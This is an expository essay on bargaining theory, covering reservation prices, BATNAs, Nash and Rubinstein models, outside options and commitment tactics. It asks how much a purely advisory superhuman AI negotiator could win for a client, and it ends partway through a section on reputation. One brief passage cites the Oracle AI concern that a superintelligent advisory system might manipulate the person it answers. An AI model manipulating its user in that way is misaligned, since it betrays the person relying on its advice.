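# How far negotiating skill can move a bargain: outside options, patience, resolve and the limits of a superhuman adviser

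## What two negotiators have to divide

Bargaining is the process by which people who would each gain from a deal settle its terms, as in house sales, wage rounds, out-of-court settlements and tariff talks. Most of these combine two activities, which the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He used "efficiency" for the search for adjustments that benefit both parties, and "distributional" for the part where more for one means less for the other. His example of the distributional part is settling the sale price of a business that has only one interested buyer.

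Economists and teachers of negotiation have argued about that price for decades. The argument now matters in practice because AI systems advise negotiators. Suppose one of these systems became far better at negotiation than any human but could only advise. How much more would its client get? Part of the answer is arithmetic, because the client can't gain more than the two sides have to divide, however skilled the adviser is.

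### A company worth 60 to its owner and 100 to a buyer

Suppose a company is worth 60 million to its owner and 100 million to the only firm that wants to buy it. If it sells for 70 million, the owner is 10 million better off than if she kept it, and the buyer is 30 million better off than without it. The owner would rather keep the company than sell it for 55 million, and the buyer would rather go without it than pay 105 million.

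A side's *reservation price* is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal: 60 for this owner, 100 for this buyer. (At exactly 60 the owner is indifferent, a wrinkle that the arithmetic can ignore.) The prices in between make up the *zone of possible agreement*, the range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. The *surplus* is the total gain from agreeing rather than not agreeing, and where price is the only issue it equals the width of the zone, here 40. A seller's *share* is the fraction of that surplus that she gets, so that

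price = 60 + share × 40.

If the seller's share is one half, the price is 80. A share of one quarter gives 70, and a share of one gives 100, which leaves the buyer no better off than without the deal.

The zone determines which prices are possible, but not which one the two sides will agree on. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote, because if both sides know the limits, then wherever they settle, at least one of them would have accepted a worse price, and the other knows it. Whether an owner says her lowest price is 65, 80 or 90, the statement is false. Yet companies do get sold, so something other than the two reservation prices must determine the price.

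### Where the two ends come from

The owner's 60 is the value to her of what she would do without this buyer. Negotiators call that fallback a *BATNA*, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. CRInfo (2003), an online reference on conflict resolution, describes it as what you can manage if the other side refuses to deal with you. Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the term in *Getting to Yes*, their 1981 guide for negotiators. Wolters Kluwer's *From theory to practice* recounts that the book used the BATNA as the standard for judging any proposed agreement. Game theorists were already working with the same idea, which they called a "threat" or "disagreement" point.

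*BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2017) lists the usual misreadings of the term, some of which matter here. A BATNA is very often a negotiated deal with somebody else, although "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", taken literally, suggests that it cannot be one. It also does not have to involve leaving. If delay strengthens one side's finances while it bankrupts the other, the stronger side's best alternative to signing today may be to keep talking and refusing. Theorists separate what a side gets by leaving for good, its outside option, from what it receives while the talks continue. Everyone has a BATNA, because some course of action always follows a refusal, even if it is a dreadful one.

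A negotiator's reservation price is the value of his BATNA, adjusted for how the BATNA differs from the deal under negotiation. *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints an illustration by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin, in which a man wants to buy a catering business and could buy another one for $190,000. If the two businesses are identical, his reservation price is $190,000. It rises to $200,000 if the business under negotiation is worth $10,000 more to him than the other, and falls to $180,000 if it is worth $10,000 less. Setting a reservation price in a lawsuit takes more judgment. A plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning $100,000 has an expected verdict of $75,000, but legal fees, strain and the risk of losing might make him accept $50,000 today. A plaintiff with the same odds who wants a jury to vindicate him in public might hold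 out for $85,000.

The owner's 60 is an estimate, and she can get it wrong. If keeping the company would actually bring her 85, she loses 5 by selling at 80, even if she bargained the buyer up from 65. Korobkin calls it the most basic negotiating mistake to accept a deal when walking away would have been better. He also cites research on the opposite error, in which litigants read the facts in their own favour and so overestimate what a trial would bring them, which narrows the range in which they could settle.

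*Resolve* is the willingness to go without a deal rather than concede. It differs from a reservation price because a resolute negotiator refuses even some terms that are better for her than no deal. Schelling imagines a buyer who would really pay twenty but is "firmly resolved", as a tactic, not to go above sixteen, even though the seller knows his true limit. The owner of the company might likewise refuse everything under 95, though her reservation price is still 60. If the buyer then walks away, she has given up a deal she would have been glad to have.

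### Three things that a negotiator might change

We can use these terms to say more exactly what it means to be "good at negotiating". A good negotiator might move the ends of the zone, raise her own share within it, or make a deal more likely.

Moving an end changes what there is to divide. Suppose a second firm offers the owner 76. Her reservation price for dealing with the original buyer rises from 60 to 76, the zone shrinks to 76 to 100, and a seller who still gets half the surplus now sells at 88 instead of 80. She has done nothing cleverer at the table. To put it generally, write L for the seller's reservation price, H for the buyer's and *s* for the seller's share. Then

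price = L + *s* × (H − L) = (1 − *s*) × L + *s* × H.

At a share of one half, raising either end of the range by a million raises the price by half a million. The formula assumes that the share stays the same when an end moves, but theories of bargaining differ on whether it does.

The effect can be large in real sales. *How No Deal Options Can Drive Great Deals*, in Ivey Business Journal, describes a consumer products company that hoped to get slightly more than the $7 million book value of a poorly performing division. The two possible buyers were bitter rivals in other markets, so for each of them, failing to buy meant losing the division to its rival, which was much worse than merely going without it. The seller kept both interested and made sure each knew about the other, and the division sold for $45 million. This account comes from the consultants who advised the seller, and nobody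 can know what a lone buyer would have paid, but eloquence is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in price.

Most people picture a skilled negotiator as someone who raises their share through better arguments, a well-judged opening offer and steadier nerves. This moves the price within the range both sides would accept, without changing the range itself.

That leaves the chance of reaching a deal. Two sides with a comfortable zone can still fail, partly because each typically knows only its own end of it. If the talks succeed with probability *p*, the seller's expected gain over keeping the company is

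*p* × share × 40.

If a negotiator gets half the surplus of 40 and talks collapse one time in four, her expected gain is 15. An adviser who only prevented the collapses would add 5. Demanding a larger share can also make agreement less likely. A seller who insists on 96 would gain 36, nine tenths of the surplus, if the buyer agreed. But if her insistence drives the buyer away more than about 44% of the time, she would do better on average with a certain sale at 80. Folberg and colleagues report Korobkin's similar conclusion that high aspirations may bring better results but more frequent impasses.

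These gains disappear when there is no zone. If the owner finds another buyer who will pay 105, the range between her reservation price and the original buyer's becomes minus 5. Rowe writes in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching handout, that a negative range allows no settlement unless one or both sides change their reservation points. If both sides care only about price, even a very skilled negotiator cannot close that sale and should not want to.

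### The simplest ceiling

On her own, the owner would have got half the surplus and sold at 80. If the ends stay at 60 and 100, even an adviser of unlimited skill can only get her a price just under 100, so it can add at most 20. If she would have sold at 70, it could add up to 30. In general, a better share can add at most (1 − *s*) × (H − L), so a poor negotiator has more to gain from help than a good one.

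If the talks might have failed without the adviser, the adviser could help a little more. The owner whose expected gain was 15 could in principle gain 40, an improvement of 25. But 40 is the whole surplus, so the owner can't gain more than that over keeping the company unless the owner's lowest acceptable price or the buyer's highest changes.

How far skill can move the price therefore depends on the width of the zone. Suppose the owner already has a firm offer of 78 from someone else, and the buyer could get an equally good company for 82. The zone now runs from 78 to 82, so the surplus is 4.

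| Seller's share | Price when the zone is 60 to 100 | Price when the zone is 78 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 78 |
| One quarter | 70 | 79 |
| One half | 80 | 80 |
| Three quarters | 90 | 81 |
| All of it | 100 | 82 |

An even split gives a price of 80 in both zones. A perfect adviser can add 20 in the wide zone, a quarter of the price, but only 2 in the narrow one, which is 2.5% of the price and might not cover the legal fees. The owner is no worse off in the narrow zone, because the rival's offer raised her lowest possible sale price from 60 to 78 before she had spoken to the buyer.

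Some practitioners hold that business deals look more like the narrow column. Sebenius quotes Martin Lipton, a well-known New York takeover lawyer, who estimated that bringing in another bidder early is worth "probably" 50 percent and bargaining harder at the end "1 or 2 percent". This is one lawyer's rough guess, and he doesn't say what the percentages are of. If he meant the price, harder bargaining on an 80 million sale brings in between 0.8 and 1.6 million. In the wide zone, that would shift the share by only 2 to 4 percentage points, a surprisingly small effect for skilled negotiators. In the narrow zone, it would shift the share by 20 to 40 points, a large effect on a small sum. His remark fits either case, so we can't tell from it alone whether skill is weak or zones are narrow.

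The ceiling also applies only when price is the sole issue. If the parties also negotiate delivery dates, warranties or the owner's future role, they can sometimes enlarge the surplus by trading concessions on one issue for gains on another.

### An adviser that cannot act

From here on, a *purely advisory system* means an AI that supplies analysis, plans and wording, while a human principal decides, speaks, pays and bears the risk. It is closely similar to the "Oracle AI" of older AI safety writing, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes as a system that only answers questions and can influence the world only through its user.

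*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the roles more finely, in an experiment where people bargained in groups of three with help from a language model. The "Advisor" proposes a move, which the human may veto. The "Coach" waits for the human to draft a move and then criticises it. The "Delegate" moves on the human's behalf. Only the Advisor and the Coach are purely advisory in the sense used here.

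Such a system could check whether the company is really worth 60 to its owner, list other firms that might bid, and estimate how high the present buyer would go. It could also write her emails and tell her to turn down 85. It cannot make a rival bid, sign the contract, or bear the loss if she refuses and the buyer leaves. The owner has to act on all of its advice herself, and she may misunderstand it, soften it or lose her nerve. Some of the advice also depends on other people. If the system names six possible bidders, the owner has to call them, and at least one has to want the company.

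None of this makes an advisory system weak. One concern in the Oracle AI literature is that a superintelligent system confined to answering questions might still do harm by manipulating the person who asks them. That concern is about whether the adviser is faithful. How much a faithful adviser could win is a separate question about bargaining. The answer depends on which of three things better advice can move, and how far: the ends of the bargaining range, the share each side gets, and the chance of a deal.

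There are three main views on what sets the terms of a deal. The first is that the split follows from what each side can do without the deal and how long each can wait, which leaves little for talk to change. The second is that the better price goes to whichever side can convince the other that it would rather have no deal than concede. The third, held by many people who teach or practise negotiation, is that skill decides a large part of the result, in which case superhuman skill should decide more of it.

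## The view that alternatives and patience fix the split

Economists knew long before Schelling that the two sides' reservation prices do not determine where between them the final price will fall. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), most economists attributed the final price to a vague "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, expected it to depend on psychological traits that their theory left out.

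In the view that alternatives and patience fix the split, negotiating ability plays no role. The split depends only on what each side has while there is no deal, how each feels about risk, and how much each loses by waiting. Someone could in principle write down these facts before the talks begin, and two people who reason well could both use them to work out the price in advance. John Nash reached this view by asking what a reasonable settlement would look like, and Ariel Rubinstein reached it by following the haggling offer by offer. The best reason to take the view seriously is that these very different approaches give the same price.

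### Nash's conditions and the product they imply

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences fully and are "equal in bargaining skill". He measured each possible deal by its *utility* to each person, a number for how much that person wants it, based on the gambles they would accept. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so he set zero at no deal. Each person's utility from a deal is then their gain over the *disagreement point*, which is what the two receive while talks continue without a deal, or if talks never end.

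Nash did not describe the talks themselves. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, and Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, restates them in plain terms:

- No other deal would be better for both sides.
- If the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Measuring one side's utility in different units changes nothing.
- If some deals that the two would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

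Only one rule meets all four conditions. The two sides choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. For the sale of the company, with gains counted in money, that product is

(price − 60) × (100 − price).

At a price of 70, the seller gains 10 and the buyer gains 30, so the product is 300. It is also 300 at a price of 90, and it peaks at 400 when the price is 80. Raising the price by a million from 70 would increase the seller's gain by 10% and reduce the buyer's by only about 3%, so the product would rise. At 80, the two percentages are equal.

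The proof starts from the deal with the largest product of gains, with utility measured in units that make each side's gain exactly 1. No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some gamble between that deal and the first one would have a larger product. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains never add up to more than 2. In that larger set, the first two conditions leave only the deal that gives 1 to each side. By the last condition, that deal is still the choice when the extra deals are removed, because none of them was chosen.

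The rule also covers swaps without money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and value them differently. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but these gains can't be compared because the two men's units have no common scale.

For a single price and two sides that care only about the money, the first two conditions are enough to give an even split, as Rasmusen points out. The others matter when the sides feel differently about risk. Suppose the buyer is risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of its gain. The product of the two sides' utilities is then (price − 60) × √(100 − price), which is largest at a price of about 86.7 million. The buyer pays almost 7 million more than the even-split price of 80 million because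 it is more averse to risk, even though it reasons as well as before.

These conditions are reasonable, but so are others. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) started from a different set of four and also arrived at a unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two solutions agree on a price of 80 when both sides care only about money, but they differ for the nervous buyer, who pays about 84.7 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. So we can't predict where two people will settle from a list of reasonable conditions alone.

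A looser version of Nash's rule drops the condition that interchangeable sides gain equally. The two sides then maximise a weighted product,

(price − 60)^*a* × (100 − price)^(1 − *a*),

and the seller's share comes out as exactly *a*. The weight looks like the natural place for skill, since Nash said that his symmetry condition expresses equality of bargaining skill. But a weight that we read off from the price afterwards explains nothing, because some weight fits any price. We need a reason for the weight that doesn't come from the result.

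### Taking turns

A sceptic could agree that 80 is a sensible price and still expect a stubborn owner to get 90. Rubinstein's 1982 model addresses this objection by describing the haggling itself. The seller names a price. The buyer either accepts it or refuses and names his own price one round later, and they can keep taking turns indefinitely. Binmore and colleagues compare the procedure to haggling in a street market or bazaar.

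Both sides lose something by waiting. A side's *discount factor* is the value today of one unit received one round later. A buyer with a factor of 0.90 values a gain of 10 million next round the same as a gain of 9 million now. A more patient side has a factor closer to 1.

If the sides can bind themselves in advance, any price in the zone is possible. If the owner is certain to refuse everything under 95, the buyer can do no better than pay 95. A buyer who is certain to refuse everything over 65 can likewise hold the owner to 65. Rubinstein allowed only threats that a side would want to carry out when the time came. A pair of plans that meets this condition is called a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can against the other's plan at every point the talks could reach, including points they never reach.

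Write d1 for the seller's discount factor and d2 for the buyer's. Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the seller asks for when it is her turn, and *y* the share that the buyer asks for himself when it is his. She asks for as much as he will stand. That leaves him indifferent between taking what she offers now and waiting a round to make his own offer:

1 − *x* = d2 × *y*.

He does the same to her when his turn comes:

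1 − *y* = d1 × *x*.

Substitute the second equation into the first, and 1 − *x* = d2 × (1 − d1 × *x*). Collecting the terms in *x* gives the share of whoever makes the first offer:

*x* = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.95 and the buyer's is 0.90. Her share is 0.10 / 0.145, or about 0.69, and the price is about 87.6 million. The buyer accepts at once because he would gain nothing by waiting. He gains 12.4 million at that price. If he refused, he could buy at 86.2 million one round later, and that gain of 13.8 million is also worth 12.4 million to him today.

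The seller can't get 95 million by insisting on it. The buyer would gain only 5 million at that price, so he would refuse and offer 86.2 million. She could repeat her demand, but the best price she can expect from another round is 87.6 million. That would give her a gain of 27.6 million next round, which is worth only 26.2 million to her now, the same as she would gain by accepting his offer. The buyer can work this out too, so her threat to hold out fails.

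This is also the only price possible in such an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues give a proof that they credit to Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *m* be the smallest share that the seller could get in any such equilibrium when she makes the first offer, and let *M* be the largest that the buyer could get when he makes it. The buyer will accept anything better than d2 × *M*, because he can't do better by waiting, so *m* is at least 1 − d2 × *M*. The seller can always refuse the buyer's offer and get at least d1 × *m*, so *M* is at most 1 − d1 × *m*. Together, these bounds imply that *m* is at least the *x* found above. A mirror-image argument shows that the seller's largest possible share is at most *x*. The proof requires each side to be certain that the other is rational and to know the other's limits. Even a slight suspicion that one of them is obstinate can change the result.

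Patience has a large effect here. If the seller had the buyer's discount factor of 0.90, her share would be 0.53 and the price 81.1. A loan that made waiting easier and raised her factor to 0.95 would be worth about 6.5 million to her. If her factor were 0.90 and the buyer's 0.95, the price would fall to 73.8.

The form of the waiting cost also matters. Each round may cost a side a fixed sum, such as lawyers' fees, instead of a fraction of its gain. In that case, Binmore and colleagues report, a seller who makes the first offer gets the whole surplus if her cost per round is lower than the buyer's, but only an amount equal to the buyer's cost per round if hers is higher. With fees of 500,000 for her and 600,000 for him, the price is 100 million. If the fees are swapped, it is 60.5 million. If they are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the two sides refuse offers for a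 while before they agree.

### Quick offers, and the way back to Nash

In the main example, the seller gets a higher price if she makes the first offer (87.6) than if the buyer does (86.2). This gap depends on how long a round lasts, and someone who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a month before making a counteroffer. So theorists look at what happens as the time between offers shrinks towards zero.

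Each discount factor then approaches 1, but they don't approach it at the same speed. Let r1 and r2 be the rates at which a gain loses value to the seller and to the buyer as time passes. As the rounds get shorter, the seller's share approaches

r2 / (r1 + r2),

whoever goes first. In the example this is 0.67, and the price is about 86.9, between the two earlier ones. If the sides are equally impatient, it is 80. Only the ratio of the rates counts. A buyer who loses value twice as fast as the seller gets a third of the surplus, whether the rates are 1% and 2% a year or 10% and 20%.

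The weighted Nash product gives the same share if each side's weight is inversely proportional to its rate. Patience therefore explains the weights, which had no explanation before. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) works out this link in two models, one where the sides settle because they dislike waiting and one where they settle because they fear that the talks will break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small.

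The breakdown version shows most easily why. Suppose neither side minds waiting, but after every refusal there is a probability *q* that something ends the talks for good and leaves both with no gain. Call the gains under the seller's proposal A for her and B for the buyer, and the gains under the buyer's proposal A′ and B′. The buyer is indifferent between accepting her proposal and risking a refusal, so B = (1 − *q*) × B′. The seller is indifferent in the same way when he proposes, so A′ = (1 − *q*) × A. It follows that

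A × B = A × (1 − *q*) × B′ = A′ × B′.

The two proposals always have the same Nash product. With *q* at 5%, the seller proposes 20.5 million for herself and 19.5 million for the buyer, the buyer proposes the reverse, and both products are 399.7. As *q* shrinks, the proposals move towards each other. Because their products stay equal, they can meet only where the product is largest, at 400, with each side gaining 20 million.

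In real talks, impatience and the risk of breakdown are usually both present. For this case, Binmore and colleagues give each side a weight of 1 divided by the sum of its discount rate and the rate at which breakdowns happen. Suppose a seller discounts at 5% a year and a buyer at 10%. With no risk of breakdown, the seller gets two thirds of the surplus and sells at 86.7. If outside events would end such talks about once a year on average, and leave both sides where they started, her share drops to 51% and the price to 80.5. The split is almost even because both sides face the same breakdown risk, which is much larger than the difference between their discount rates.

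When offers follow each other quickly, bargainers lose little by waiting one round. If that loss is small compared with the steps in which prices move, the single equilibrium disappears. Binmore and colleagues show that if two equally patient people must divide a dollar into whole cents, and their common discount factor is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium. In the company's case, one cent in the dollar corresponds to a step of 400,000 in the price. People sell companies at round figures and answer each other within hours, so the problem could arise in practice. Binmore and colleagues think that bargainers usually judge time more coarsely than money, which would preserve the single equilibrium, but this is their judgement rather than a finding.

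### A rival bid as a floor

So far, the owner's 60 has been the value to her of keeping and running the company while talks continue without a deal. Suppose another buyer makes her a firm offer of 75. This is an outside option, because she has to leave the talks to take it. If this offer replaced 60 as her disagreement point, the two sides would split the remaining 25 evenly, at a price of 87.5.

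Binmore and colleagues describe a result by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton for a turn-taking model in which the two sides are equally patient and either may leave after refusing an offer. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than its owner would get by staying. If a seller would get 80 from the first buyer and threatens to take a rival bid of 75 instead, the buyer has no reason to believe her, and the price stays at 80. She really would take a rival bid of 85, so the buyer must pay 85 to keep her. He need not pay more, because at 85 she gains nothing by leaving. With quick offers and equal patience, the price is the higher of 80 and the rival bid, a result called the *outside option principle*.

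| Rival bid | Price by the outside option principle | Price by splitting the difference above the rival bid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| 65 | 80 | 82.5 |
| 75 | 80 | 87.5 |
| 85 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 95 | 95 | 97.5 |

(When the rounds last some time, the seller who opens gets slightly more. With factors of 0.95 on both sides and a rival bid of 85, the price is 85.75.)

The two rules lead to very different advice. If an adviser finds a second bidder at 75, the owner gains 7.5 million under the rule in the right-hand column and nothing under the rule in the middle column. The earlier fixed-share formula, in which a rival offer of 76 raised the price to 88, follows the right-hand rule. Under the outside option principle, that offer leaves the price at 80.

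The right rule depends on how she would come to take the rival's offer. If she would have to choose to leave, the offer only sets a minimum for what she gets. If an outside event might end the talks after any refusal and force her to take the offer, then 75 is part of what disagreement brings her, and an even split of the amount above 75 is correct. Abreu and Manea (2026) note this exception in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* and also credit it to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton.

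In wage talks, economists commonly use the wages that striking workers could earn elsewhere as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. Binmore and colleagues argue that the disagreement point should instead be what each side receives during the strike, such as strike pay for the workers and whatever the employer still earns, and that other jobs matter only if they pay more than the workers would get by settling. Economists have since tested the two views in laboratory experiments and against wage data.

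Small changes in the procedure can undo the principle. In the version above, a side can leave only after hearing an offer and refusing it, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. Shaked studied a version where a side can also leave just after the other has refused its offer, as when someone makes a final offer by telephone. This version has some equilibria in which the other side believes the offer is final and others in which it doesn't.

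When a second buyer bargains for himself, the price can also depend on the bargaining procedure, even if the alternatives and everyone's patience stay the same. Suppose the second firm has made no firm bid but would pay up to 90 million. Binmore and colleagues describe two procedures. In the first, the owner announces a price to both firms, and if both refuse it, they make counter-offers at the same time. With quick offers, the company goes to the first buyer for about 90 million. In the second, she telephones one firm at a time and can hang up only when it is her turn to make an offer, so a firm that has just refused her always gets to make a counter-offer before she can call the other. The price is then about 80 million, the same as if there were no second firm.

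### Why skill has no place

By design, nothing in these calculations depends on how well anybody talks. Binmore and colleagues list "How can I improve my bargaining skills?" among the psychological questions that their approach leaves out. Both sides reason perfectly and know each other's limits and patience, and in the basic model the first offer is accepted.

An adviser can then only correct its client's errors. For the owner with a factor of 0.95 facing the buyer with 0.90, the best advice is to ask for 87.6. If she would have asked for 83 because she hadn't worked out how much he loses by waiting, that advice is worth 4.6 million to her. If she would have asked for 92, he would have refused and offered 86.2 a round later, and the delay and lower price together would have cost her about 2.7 million in today's value. No adviser can get her more than 87.6, so a superhuman system would be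 worth the same to her as any adviser who could calculate that price.

Even if toughness is a skill, adding it to a bargaining model need not make the split uneven. In Rubinstein's model, as Rasmusen observes, the proposer can ask for more without risk up to the point where the other side would refuse, and gains nothing by asking for more than that. Rasmusen built a model in which toughness has a more gradual effect. Each side chooses how tough to be. Its share is its own toughness divided by the two sides' total, and the chance that the talks collapse is that total divided by 12. Both sides choose a toughness of 3, so they split the surplus evenly when they agree, and the talks collapse half the time. The split stays even because a side that is getting more has more to lose from a collapse, and so has less reason to push. Rasmusen adds that giving the sides unequal "bargaining strength"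 produces an unequal split, though that strength is then an assumption of the model, like the weight in Nash's product.

This argument is persuasive when neither side makes mistakes, but it is a weaker guide for a seller whose buyer does. The model doesn't include buyers who make mistakes, yet if this buyer would panic and pay 92, an adviser who could predict that would be worth another 4.4 million to the seller. Supporters of the view therefore also have to claim that when enough is at stake, the people on the other side make few such errors or have advisers who catch them.

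### Two buyers and many prices

Alternatives and patience don't always determine the split, even when nobody makes mistakes. Rubinstein's model has a single equilibrium when two people divide a sum, but that result doesn't extend to three. Binmore and colleagues describe an example of Shaked's in which three people take turns to propose a division and all must agree. If a unit next round is worth at least half a unit today, any division can be an equilibrium. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that even two patient and fully rational bargainers can have many equilibria, some with long delays, if what they receive during a disagreement depends on what they do in the meantime. In certain cases there is still only one equilibrium.

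The most damaging case for the view is the ordinary one of a seller with two competing buyers, because it challenges the outside option principle itself. Abreu and Manea study a seller who chooses which of two buyers to approach in each round. Either the seller or that buyer is then picked at random to make an offer, and if the other refuses, the seller chooses again. Everyone knows everyone's values. In the running example, the first buyer would pay up to 100 and the second up to 90, so the surplus is 40 with the first and 30 with the second. The outside option principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at 90.

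That prediction is correct if the seller and both buyers behave the same way in every round, whatever has happened before. Very little competition is needed to produce the predicted result. If everyone's discount factor is 0.99, the seller turns to the weaker buyer in only about one round in fifty, but this raises the expected price from 80 to nearly 90.

But rational people can also take the past into account. Abreu and Manea prove that when they may do so and are very patient, the seller can get anywhere from half the higher value to all of it. For the owner this means any price from 80 to 100. The price can't fall below 80 because a second buyer can never leave her worse off than she would be with the first alone. Above 80, the sale may also come late or go to the buyer who values the company less.

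The low prices arise when all three expect the seller to be loyal, meaning that she will almost certainly go back to the same buyer after talks with him fail. The buyer she is talking to then has little to fear from the other and bargains almost as if he were alone. With a factor of 0.99 and an expected price of 85, she returns to the stronger buyer about 99% of the time and to the weaker one about 96% of the time. She gets only half the benefit of having a second bidder.

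The high prices come from the seller's threat to waste time. If the stronger buyer refuses her offer, she spends several rounds in fruitless talks with the weaker one before returning to him. If she refuses the stronger buyer's offer, they try again in the next round. His refusal therefore delays a deal by several rounds and hers by only one, which has the same effect as making him less patient. With *T* wasted rounds and very patient players, her share of the larger surplus is (*T* + 1) / (*T* + 2). Three wasted rounds give a price of 92, and eight give 96. The threat is credible because all three would take an early return as a switch to the ordinary equilibrium, in which she earns less, so she prefers to wait. The same threat works even if the weaker buyer would pay only 65, an alternative that the outside option principle treats as irrelevant.

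Abreu and Manea look for the mildest extra assumptions that would restore the principle, and propose two. The first is that a failed round with a buyer cannot raise his chance of getting the company, relative to his rival's, by more than some fixed factor, however large. This rules out the extreme loyalty and guarantees the seller at least 90. The second is that she never approaches a buyer hoping that the talks will fail, which rules out the wasted rounds. With both assumptions, very patient players end up at 90, even though they may still take some notice of the past. With a rival as strong as this one, neither assumption is enough alone.

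Both sound like descriptions of normal behaviour, and Abreu and Manea call them "intuitively plausible", though they see no need to be dogmatic about them. But they are assumptions about how people treat each other after a refusal, not about what each side could do without the deal or how long it can wait. How buyer and seller meet also matters. If chance decides which buyer the owner talks to in each round, she can no longer avoid the stronger one, and the range of prices narrows. No equilibrium then has a price below 85, and Abreu and Manea construct one at about 88.6 and others close to 100. With a rival who would pay only 65, the only possible price is 80.

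The range is 20 million, which is as much as an adviser of unlimited skill could add to an even split of the original surplus. But an adviser cannot simply pick the equilibrium that suits its client. In the loyal equilibrium at 85, the seller is indifferent between the two buyers in every round. If her adviser privately tells her to try the other buyer after a refusal, she gains nothing, because that buyer also expects her to be loyal and offers her no more. To get 90, she would have to change what both buyers believe she will do when they turn her down.

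## The view that credible resolve fixes the split

If a price depends on what people expect to happen after a refusal, a negotiator can move the price by changing those expectations. Rubinstein's model rules this out because it excludes empty threats. Supporters of a second view think the model therefore omits much of what bargainers struggle over. A negotiator can make her refusal easier to believe by arranging her affairs so that she really would rather walk away than concede. Her refusal also becomes easier to believe if the other side suspects that she is too stubborn to concede even when she should.

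### Binding oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints his 1956 essay, Schelling (1980) traced bargaining power to "the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would rather go without the house. If the seller learns of the bet, she knows she must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet makes the buyer's claim that he won't pay more true, so he doesn't need to bluff.

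The owner of the company could try the same thing. To commit herself to refusing everything under 95 million, she would have to promise to forfeit at least 35 million if she accepted less. With a smaller forfeit, she would still gain by selling at just under 95 million. If the buyer gives in, she never pays the forfeit.

The seller can sometimes get such a bet cancelled. In Schelling's example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. A contract of this kind often just moves the negotiation to the third party, so it works best when the third party is hard to reach.

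More ordinary commitments rest on authority and reputation. A purchasing agent may be unable to spend more than $16,000 because the board that set the limit can't meet again for months. Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that $2 is within reach, so that the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less. In both cases the negotiator gains by having less freedom to concede. Schelling therefore disliked the phrase "bargaining skill". He thought intelligence and skill in debate could be a handicap, since a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem "as obstinate as a truly obstinate man". He also questioned the common advice to choose good negotiators and give them full authority.

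### When both sides try it

If commitments are absolute and everyone sees them immediately, the first side to make one wins. But Schelling also considered two people who bargain by letter, each bound from the moment of signing. If their letters cross in the post, there is no sale, even though both wanted one.

The economist Vincent Crawford modelled such collisions in 1982. Both sides choose at the same time whether to attempt a commitment, and only each side knows how much it would lose by backing down. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that talks in this model can end in disagreement, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when large losses from backing down are unlikely. This is surprising, because one would expect commitments that seldom hold to do less harm.

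A simplified version with the company's numbers shows why they can do more. Suppose the owner can announce that she won't sell below 96 million, and the buyer that he won't pay above 64 million. Each announcement has an even chance of binding the side that makes it. If only one side is bound, the other accepts that side's price and gains 4 million. If neither is bound, they settle at 80 million, and if both are, there is no sale. Announcing raises the owner's average gain from 20 million to 28 million if the buyer makes no announcement, and from 12 million to 15 million if he does. The same is true for the buyer, so each side does better by announcing, whatever the other does. But when both announce, each gains an average of 15 million, instead of the 20 million each would have gained if neither had, and the company goes unsold one time in four.

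If announced commitments held more than 80% of the time, a side that expected the other to announce one would do better not to announce its own. One side could then commit and the other give way, avoiding deadlock. When commitments are less reliable, both sides are tempted to make them, so two excellent advisers, each giving its own client the right advice, would lead both clients to commit and risk deadlock.

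In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets the two sides try again after a deadlock. In each round they name their demands, and if these clash, each can stick to its own or accept the other's offer. Accepting has a cost that rises with the amount conceded. Many outcomes are possible in general, but if the two never stay with a plan when another would suit both better, they agree at once, and as the costs of conceding become very high, only one division remains possible. In the simplest version, with equally patient sides, each side's share works out to be proportional to its own cost per unit conceded. If conceding costs the owner three times as much as the buyer, she gets three quarters of the surplus and sells at 90. She doesn't bear that cost, because the two agree before either has to concede.

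Dutta therefore warns against greed. The other side can back down when the demand is moderate, but will hold firm against an extreme one because conceding would mean losing too much.

### A small chance of real obstinacy

Few negotiators can place an enforceable bet on their own behaviour, but many can act stubborn. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, worked out when this works. In their model, each side is probably rational but has a small chance of being an *obstinate type*, which always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and refuses all others. Neither side knows which type the other is.

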